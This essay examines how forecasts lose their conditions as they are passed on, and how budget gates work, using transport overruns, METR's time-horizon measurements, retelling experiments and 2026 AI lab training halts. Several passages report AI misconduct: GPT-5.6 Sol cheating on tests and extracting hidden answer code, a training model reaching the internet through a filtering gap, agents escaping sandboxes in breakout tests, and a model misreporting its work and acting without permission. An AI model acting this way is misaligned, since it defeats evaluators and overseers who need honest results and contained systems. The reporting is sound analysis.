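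The Swedish figures also suggest an innocent explanation. The most common change between those two stages was close to zero, and a minority of projects with huge increases accounted for most of the average increase. Planners seem to have estimated the most likely cost. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of costing $100 million and a 30% chance of costing $200 million. The most likely cost is $100 million but the average is $130 million, so if a planner truthfully reports the most likely cost, actual costs will exceed the estimate by 30% on average. This can't be the whole explanation for Flyvbjerg's data, because only 30% of projects in the example exceed their estimate, compared with 86% in his data.

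Deliberate understatement of costs certainly happens, but the size of overruns doesn't show how common it is. Eliasson points out that Sweden's transport agency gains nothing by misrepresenting individual costs, because its total budget doesn't depend on them, whereas a project's local supporters gain a lot. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculated that road estimates were more accurate because American states receive much of their highway money by formula, while rail projects often have to win votes or compete for grants. If they are right, competition for money is a large part of the problem. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had too little data on private projects to tell whether companies do better, so applying their figures to AI laboratories would be a guess.

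### Managers who stake their reputations

For *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School followed several investment proposals through a large American corporation. He found that the crucial step usually came before top executives saw a proposal, when a middle manager decided to sponsor it. Sponsors staked their reputation for good judgement on the result, and top executives seldom rejected the proposals that reached them.

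This arrangement has advantages. A sponsor who will suffer if the project fails has good reason to examine it closely, and often understands it better than the executives do. The executives may base their approval partly on their judgement of the sponsor, which is sensible when information about the project is hard to verify.

The team may treat "this works if we get the chips by March" as part of the forecast, but once a manager has publicly backed the project, the same sentence can sound like a lack of confidence or an excuse prepared in advance. The manager also has less reason to look for new conditions. Top executives then choose among only the proposals that someone chose to sponsor, so the figures they see already contain the optimistic errors of that first selection.

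### When reputation and audits help

Teams and executives usually deal with each other more than once, which should discourage exaggeration. Suppose an exaggerated forecast wins a team an extra $10 million this year, and being caught would cost it $4 million a year for the next five years. The team comes out ahead on average only if the chance of being caught is below 50%. Leaving out a condition helps keep that chance low, because the team can bring up the condition after a failure and truthfully say it wasn't met.

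Reputations also take a long time to form. Suppose two teams each claim a 70% chance of success for every project, but the true chance is 70% for one team and 40% for the other. An executive who stops trusting any team with five or fewer successes in ten projects will wrongly distrust the accurate team about 15% of the time and keep trusting the other about 17% of the time. That rule is tolerable if projects last a month. If each project is a large training run, ten could take a decade, and the team's members may work somewhere else by then.

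Audits can speed this up by penalizing false statements. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik models a speaker who can make some statements freely but faces a penalty for misreporting in others. As the penalty shrinks, the model approaches ordinary cheap talk, so an audit with trivial penalties may achieve little. Flyvbjerg and colleagues wanted financial, professional or even criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors. Harsh penalties for honest misses would discourage people from proposing anything uncertain.

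There is some evidence that outside checks work before the money is committed. Eliasson cites a study of Norwegian projects in which cost overruns fell radically after the government introduced external review of the initial estimates. An agency can also avoid overruns by padding its estimates, which Eliasson suggests as a possible explanation for Italian authorities overestimating what their projects needed. (Another check is to forecast from the results of comparable past projects.)

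Auditors need a record of what the forecast assumed. In Sweden, planning documents may note what officials added to a project or removed from it, but Eliasson found that they rarely put a cost on each change. Final reports have the same gap, so an auditor can see that a railway cost more than expected but can't tell how much of the increase came from a bad forecast and how much from changes to the project.

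## How caveats disappear as forecasts are passed on and summarised

An executive may never hear a forecast's conditions, even if the team stated them honestly. In a large organisation, a forecast usually reaches the top through several people, and each of them shortens it. *Organizations*, a classic of management theory first published in 1958, calls it "uncertainty absorption" when people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion (March and Simon, 1993).

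Suppose a researcher fits a curve to twelve small training runs and concludes that a new method should halve a large model's error, provided the training data stay the same. Her team leader reports that the method should halve the error, but leaves out the condition. A planner then enters "error: −50%" in a spreadsheet. Shortening the result at each step was reasonable, since executives don't have time to study twelve training runs. But an executive who sees only the spreadsheet can't recover the condition, and can judge the figure only by how much they trust the people who supplied it.

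Even a condition that stays in the document may go unread. Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that organisations often gather information to show that they make decisions properly. In a passage quoted in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, managers "ask for reports and do not read them". Sometimes they act first and receive the information later. They also collect more than they can use because they expect people to criticise their decisions afterwards. If executives want a report mainly as proof of diligence, a caveat on page 40 is enough for that purpose. The team can show that it stated the condition, and executives who didn't read that far can truthfully deny knowing about it.

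### What METR's time horizons leave out

The time horizon is probably the best-known single figure for what an AI model can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR gives each model over a hundred tasks, tries each task six times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

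P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as at 50%, which makes β about 0.86. With that value, a model with a ten-hour 50% horizon would have these success rates:

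| Success rate required | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 98% | 7 minutes |

The figures in the last two rows are only extrapolated from the curve. METR can't yet estimate a horizon for 99% success, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. But the success rate matters to anyone planning to hand work to the model. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors published a list of common misreadings (METR, 2026). He pointed out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. He also warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

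The figure also applies mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The human times come from skilled contractors new to the task, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but an employee who already knew the code might need much less. This would matter at a company like Meta, which wanted agents to take over work from people who knew its systems well.

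The measurement is imprecise even for the right kind of work. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January list states that its author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. The critique *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. If a model solves 7 out of 14, its true success rate could plausibly be between 23% and 77%. METR has since enlarged the suite, but in March METR (2026) also reported fixing a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

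METR's author cares more about the long-run trend than about any one model, and the trend is better established because it covers a wide range of task lengths. But forecasts based on the trend also have conditions. His example is the AI Futures timelines model, which estimates when AI could automate coding. It relies on an assumption about how much faster time horizons will grow as they lengthen, and there is little data on this. Changing that assumption alone can move the date from 2028 to 2050, so anyone who repeats only one of those years leaves out the condition that matters most.

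### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how METR treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
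|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a manager who wants to know how much useful work the model will do, since a faked result is worthless. It makes less sense for someone judging how dangerous the model might be, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The safety team may therefore need to plan for a higher figure than the product team, and both teams should know which figure they are using.

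METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. It also included the caveat that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and said it hadn't changed any conclusions for them. But OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that relied on private information.

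At least some of the press kept these caveats, which were the most interesting part of this story. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the scoring problem in its headline and explained the 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quoted METR's statement that none of the numbers was robust.

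A caveat is easier to lose when the number looks normal without it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its data directly from METR, but its summary describes a model's score as "the longest task that the model can complete". This omits the 50% success rate and misdescribes how models behave. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The omission looks like ordinary shortening, since Epoch AI specialises in this kind of data and describes METR's methodology on the same page. But a planner who copied the summary into a budget proposal would be promising a capability that METR did not measure.

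### Retelling an economic forecast

Experiments suggest that people lose information about a forecast's reliability when they pass it on, even when they are trying to be faithful. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a one-minute forecast about the economy and recorded a voice message passing it on. The forecasts predicted either a rise or a fall, and varied in whether the speaker seemed certain and well informed. Participants were paid according to how closely their retelling's effect on listeners' beliefs matched the original's. Other participants heard either an original or a retelling.

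| What the researchers changed | Effect on listeners to the original | Effect on listeners to a retelling | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a fall or a rise | 1.37 | 0.88 | About a third |
| Weak or strong reliability | 1.18 | 0.12 | About nine-tenths |

The effects are measured in standard deviations of listeners' beliefs about the forecast's direction and its reliability. If a second retelling lost the same proportion of each kind of information as the first, about 44% of the information about direction and about 1% of the information about reliability would remain.

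Fewer than 30% of the longest tenth of retellings mentioned reliability, even though they were about as long as the originals, so lack of space doesn't explain the loss. Using numbers didn't prevent it either, since the main results were the same when the original speaker gave both the forecast and their confidence as percentages. In the abstract of a revised version, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) describe the loss of reliability as more than twice that of the claim. The earlier version said about three times, so the exact ratio isn't settled.

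Retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and reliable ones seem less reliable, by about the same amount. After one retelling, a team that had spent months testing its forecast would get hardly any more credit than a team that had guessed. That gives teams another reason not to test their forecasts, besides the incentives to overstate that come from competing for a budget.

The people retelling the forecasts rated information about reliability as important as the forecast itself, and most expected it to be easier to communicate. They could remember it when the researchers asked afterwards, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to pass on both kinds of information, participants preserved the information about reliability as well as they did the forecast.

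That remedy takes unusually little effort, and managers could copy it by asking how sure a team is and what its forecast depends on. They probably don't ask often enough. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that people requesting information almost never asked how reliable it was.

A specific condition may be more likely than general doubt to be kept when a forecast is passed on. Graeber and colleagues found that expressions of reliability are much more alike than the claims they accompany, which may make them harder to recall. A condition such as "if the supplier gets the lease by March" is more distinctive than "maybe", so it may be easier to remember. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiments varied reliability and didn't test conditions of this kind.

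The participants also had no stake in the forecasts, and people with an opinion are less even-handed. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reviews earlier findings that people tend to pass on information that fits their own view of a risk and neglect the rest, so a group can become more alarmed, or more relaxed, than the original information justified. A manager who is keen on a project would then be more likely to leave out its conditions than its promised results, without intending to.

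None of these participants was dividing a budget. There is less evidence from real organisations, but some of it is serious. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND review of the 2002 American intelligence estimate on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The estimate's executive summary left out several qualifiers that were in the full text, and officials treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command. During Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers heard a short oral summary of the foam analysis that left out the main uncertainties. In both cases, the people at the top could have consulted a written source.

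### Whether listeners mind uncertainty

Advisers may leave out caveats because they expect listeners to think less of advisers who include them. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) confirmed earlier findings that people prefer confident advisers. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they didn't mind uncertainty in the advice itself, and rated advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely at least as highly as those who claimed certainty. One exception, noted in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

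Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked participants to choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast if it came with a confidence interval, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

So a team could say "70% if we get the chips, 30% if we don't" in a confident voice and lose nothing with this kind of listener. But the participants weren't choosing between rival teams that each wanted money, and an executive who must pick one may still be drawn to the higher number. Some experts also object on principle to giving ranges. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, they feel that stating uncertainty explicitly implies more precision than they have. Without a range, though, the decision-maker has to guess how strong the evidence is, and may guess badly.

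Journalists have a stronger reason to cut caveats. *How journalists deal with scientific uncertainty* (2018) describes reporters who leave out an uncertain claim if admitting the uncertainty would ruin its news value. Others report the claim with a reservation or add a comment from a critical scientist. Mentioning uncertainty usually made a story less newsworthy, but occasionally the uncertainty was itself newsworthy, as it later was with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

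The wording of the original announcement still affects news coverage. Gustafson and Rice cite a 2016 study by Sumner and colleagues, which found that press releases with caveats lead to more caveats in the resulting news. Companies therefore have some responsibility for how reporters describe their forecasts, though they can't fully control it. For example, OpenAI included the words "secured to date" in its compute pledge, but some reports dropped them within days.

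### Summaries written by language models

Language models now do some of this shortening. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole group, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table gives the number of broad conclusions in summaries of 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had broad conclusions.

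| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for no inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Some of these changes are harmless, such as "did not" becoming "does not", but others remove conditions that readers need. One study found that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into a claim that the drug is effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes. A forecast that holds for one dataset, one training method and one budget could lose its conditions in the same way.

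Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries by medical experts writing for other experts. They report that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but that figure is an odds ratio of 4.85. Odds are the number of cases with a broad conclusion divided by the number without, and when broad conclusions are common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of probabilities. They similarly describe LLaMA 3.3 70B as 39 times more likely than the original abstracts to give a broad conclusion, though the counts were 89 and 20, a ratio of about 4.5. The paper's abstract gives the 4.85 odds ratio in brackets, but people who repeat "nearly five times" will probably leave it out.

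The human summaries in that comparison set a high standard because medical experts wrote them, and press officers might exaggerate more. Results also varied a lot between models. Summaries by the three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions compared with 20 in the medical abstracts, so a larger test might have found a difference. The researchers tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for current models.

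A follow-up tested how two later models judge claims, rather than how they summarise them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions in different wordings and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how widely each finding applied. Some wordings were generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", some were in the past tense, and some included "might" or "the study suggests". Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the generic statements as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points.

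An expert who writes "the method scales" may therefore mean something narrower than readers outside the field understand, and a model may interpret it more broadly still. The researchers also asked people and models which wording would best report a typical finding. Only 6% of people chose the unqualified generic statement, but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. Not all models did this. DeepSeek usually chose "the study suggests", as most people did.

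Neither study looked at companies' planning papers or observed a budget decision. OpenAI's researchers already hand a great deal of work to agents, so someone there has probably used a model to condense a long proposal, but that is an inference from how much they use the tools.

When a language model writes the summary, the wording of the instructions matters. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, asking for a summary without inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The reminder that worked on people in Graeber and colleagues' experiment named the information they had to include. A request to list every condition, success rate and restriction of scope would be more like that reminder. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test such a request, but a company could do so in an afternoon on old proposals whose conditions it already knows.

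## Cases in which an unmet condition held back work or money

A forecast is less likely to lose its condition if chips or money are held back until someone shows that the condition has been met. This kind of decision point is called a gate. How well a gate works depends on who can hold back the resources, what test they apply, and what happens if nobody decides. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work they had planned. Two of OpenAI's investors had earlier made their funding conditional, and the US Defense Department has used formal gates for decades.

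### Work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Most of the halts came after AI agents reached the internet or other organisations' computers without permission. Many of the halts affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| What stopped | Condition for restarting | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: usual work of about 150 product engineers (April) | Each team meets its security criteria | Most teams returned by early summer |
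| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models (summer) | Evaluators adopt new precautions | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments (summer) | Real-time monitoring | Most resumed after several weeks |
| OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard (7 August) | Work meets the standard | Resumed in stages |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release (disclosed 18 August) | Safer environments and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
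| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (disclosed 18 August) | More evidence of safety and alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models (20 September) | Repairs, tested by agents trying to escape | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Better behaviour in alignment tests | Release dropped, base model kept |
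| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model (30 November) | Satisfactory progress on safety | Delayed until at least January 2027 |

OpenAI had published the condition for the 7 August halt more than a year earlier. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model with "Critical" capability. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level of capability for Astra, which was still in development. This uncertainty was enough to stop the work, and each part remained paused until it met the new standard. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into secure environments,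 a higher priority than the Superalignment team had for chips.

OpenAI set a vaguer test for restarting its largest run. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would first use smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and safeguards, but gave no score the model had to reach. Ten days later it restarted the run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new requirements were in place by then. OpenAI both wrote these requirements and decided when it had met them.

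In September an OpenAI model in training used a gap in network filtering to consult an outside chatbot, which wasn't part of its task. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began a review three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop didn't happen as staff expected, which confused them. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false. It isn't clear whether this alert was of that kind.

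OpenAI then stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to break out of its repaired research systems. Some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

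OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI lost a release but kept most of what it had paid for, since it planned to train the same base model further. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. He had a point, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back as well.

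### What Anthropic stopped before and after the July incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two large interruptions in April, months before the incidents that made the news. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, so it directed a company-wide effort that could override other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team stayed on this work until it met strict criteria for returning.

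In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and software in which models train) for about a month. It had been producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and returned each one to training only after someone had fixed it. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training.

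Anthropic also admits that the security effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, where the July incidents occurred. A team could therefore meet all its criteria while the company remained exposed in an area they didn't cover.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest AI model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and said no particular incident had prompted it. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that over 100 staff are moving to safety work. Nothing in the report of the decision suggests that Anthropic's policy required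 the delay, and nine months earlier the company had dropped its broad promise to pause.

### What the halts cost

OpenAI wrote that its security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total and published a figure only for the monitoring overhead. At Anthropic, 150 engineers working elsewhere for two or three months amounts to 25 to 38 engineer-years, not counting the researchers' time or the unbuilt features.

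The delay may matter more than the labour. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. But Anthropic can still use its chips during such a delay to serve customers or run experiments. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay itself.

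### Whether the conditions came before the incidents

The record largely supports the sceptical view that the companies stopped because they had been publicly embarrassed, and that the halts are therefore little evidence of whether they would honour a condition set in advance. Of the nine halts in the table, only OpenAI's suspension of Astra work clearly rests on a threshold the company had already published. That suspension came within weeks of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, when the company was under close scrutiny. The published rule also required only that safeguards be sufficient, and OpenAI was still defining the stricter security requirements after it had stopped the work.

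OpenAI presents its August training pause as acting on a standing commitment to slow or stop when proceeding would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". That commitment did exist in some form, but it includes no test for what is unacceptable, so in practice the incident determined what counted as unacceptable.

The sceptic's case is weaker for Anthropic's two interruptions in April and its delay in November, because no public incident forced them. But the managers who made these decisions had become worried, and might have decided otherwise. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers that kind of judgement a good sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Axios saw no assurance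 that companies would keep doing this under market pressure.

Halts that follow incidents can still be useful. OpenAI extended its monitoring after July, and in September its monitors caught a model's unauthorised behaviour within minutes. But a company can learn this way only from failures it notices and survives, so the most serious risks need conditions set in advance.

### Requiring a safety case before training continues

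A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This requirement would change the default, so that a run stops unless someone has made the argument for continuing it. NASA's engineers, by contrast, had to show that Columbia was in danger before they could get pictures of its wing.

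The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new abilities bring new complications. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on older industries such as aviation to criticise how AI researchers have been building safety cases.

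By November OpenAI had gone somewhat further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. An internal advisory group "may" review the company's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. If these are the only checks, the same company proposes the run, writes the argument and accepts it.

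According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Outside rules could address this. OpenAI has proposed common standards under which every company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would base them partly on how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist admits is hard to compare between laboratories.

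### SoftBank's $40 billion and Nvidia's $100 billion

Investors can build gates more easily than employees can, because they can keep their money. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank announced an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and $30 billion in December. If OpenAI hadn't restructured as a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year, the total could fall to $20 billion. Many headlines gave only the $40 billion. A reader who thought the restructuring 70% likely should have expected about $34 billion:

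0.7 × $40 billion + 0.3 × $20 billion = $34 billion

SoftBank also planned to pass $10 billion of the investment to others, so it intended to put in at most $30 billion itself. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion in December.

Outsiders could confirm whether this condition was met, because a restructuring is a legal event. The condition also had a deadline, and the terms set the smaller payment that would apply if OpenAI missed it. But the condition protected SoftBank's position as a shareholder and had nothing to do with what OpenAI's models could do.

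Under a letter of intent announced in September 2025, Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, releasing the money in stages as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. That is about $10 billion a gigawatt, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. The letter wasn't a binding contract, and two months later Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never reach a final agreement.

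The two companies replaced the plan before the first gigawatt was due. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into a new funding round, which press reports described as separate from the deployment milestones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the following month that the full $100 billion was unlikely because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia had agreed to less than a third of that amount, though OpenAI hadn't missed a milestone. The $100 billion depended on a signed contract as well as the gigawatts, and the contract, the less conspicuous condition, was never signed.

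### Readiness gates in American defence

Weapons programmes often depend on technology that doesn't work yet. The Defense Department judges how close it is to working with technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that began at NASA. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 6, engineers have tested a prototype in a relevant environment, which can be a realistic simulation. At level 7, they have tested it in the conditions in which soldiers or pilots would use it, and at level 9, the finished system has worked on real missions.

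GAO has long argued that a programme should reach level 7 before full development begins. In its 2006 assessment of major weapons programmes, GAO reported that development costs had grown by about 5% on average in programmes that started with mature technology and by about 35% in those that didn't.

Waiting for the technology to mature probably wouldn't save the whole $3 billion, because programmes that start with immature technology tend to be more ambitious, and ambitious programmes can overrun for many other reasons. Waiting is also a disadvantage if an adversary is moving faster.

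In 2006 Congress wrote a version of this gate into law. Before a major programme could enter full development, a senior official had to certify that its technology had worked in a relevant environment, which is roughly level 6, lower than GAO wanted. The official could waive the requirement if the department could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives, but had to give Congress the reasons, on the record and under their own name. Since 2016 the Pentagon has also had a faster route for prototypes that skips this decision point.

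Cancellation by default is hard to enforce when officials regard a weapon as indispensable, because they have no real alternative to paying for it. Under a separate law, a weapons programme ends if its unit cost rises far enough above the original estimate, unless the defense secretary certifies that it should continue, for example because it is essential and has no cheaper alternative. The Sentinel nuclear missile reached that point in January 2024. Six months later the department certified it at an estimated cost of about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate. The department also withdrew its earlier approval for full development and ordered a restructuring, so the law changed the programme but did not end it.

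### Forecasting from comparable projects

Gates catch a bad forecast once work is under way, whereas planners use reference class forecasting to try to improve the forecast before work starts. They choose a group of similar past projects, find out how far each one missed its estimate, and adjust the new estimate to reflect the spread of those errors.

In 2004, Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote guidance for the British government that used his data on transport projects to set standard additions to budgets.

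| Type of project | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

A railway estimated to cost £100 million would therefore need a budget of £157 million if the government wanted to be 80% sure of having enough.

A forecast based on the success rate of comparable projects accounts for lost conditions without anyone having to list them. Suppose 30 of 100 such projects succeeded. Some of the other 70 failed because money ran short or a supplier was late, so the 30% rate already reflects how often conditions usually fail. A team that claims a 70% chance of success "if all goes well" has to explain why its conditions are less likely to fail than those of other projects.

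Batselier and Vanhoucke tested the method on real projects in 2016 and found that it predicted both cost and duration better than the usual alternatives, which simulate a project's tasks or extrapolate from its progress so far. That result depends on having close comparisons. Critics also dispute the transport data behind the British figures, and a generous allowance may tempt a contractor to spend it. An AI company could find reasonable comparisons for a late data centre or a delayed release, but it would have much more trouble finding them for an automated AI researcher, because nobody has built one yet.

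### Attaching a warning sign to each assumption

Assumption-based planning suits cases with no good precedent. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army and published it in 1993. The planner starts from an existing plan and asks what must be true for it to work. An assumption matters if the plan would have to change without it, and it is vulnerable if it could plausibly fail within the period of the plan. For each assumption that is both, the planner does three things:

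- choose a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption is failing
- look for shaping actions, which make it more likely to hold
- prepare hedging actions in case it fails anyway

Meta's plan to replace staff with agents assumed that more code would bring more finished features. As a signpost, Meta could have required features to rise at least half as much as code changes before any layoffs. By its own count in June, the rise in features fell far short of that. Automating code review would have been a shaping action. Leaving the larger cuts until November was in effect a hedge, and the part of the plan that served Meta best.

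A signpost can hold back work or money only if someone has agreed beforehand what to do when it appears and has the authority to do it. Someone also has to keep checking for it and take the warnings seriously, which Anthropic's reviewers didn't always do.

There is less evidence for this method than for reference class forecasting. RAND's case for it rests mostly on accounts of how the Army and other organisations used it, not on comparisons of plans made with and without it. Such comparisons would be difficult because a plan that survives a failed assumption may have done so through good signposts or through luck. However, the method costs little and produces a written list of conditions that someone can check later. Few of the forecasts behind the AI companies' budgets appear to have had such a list.
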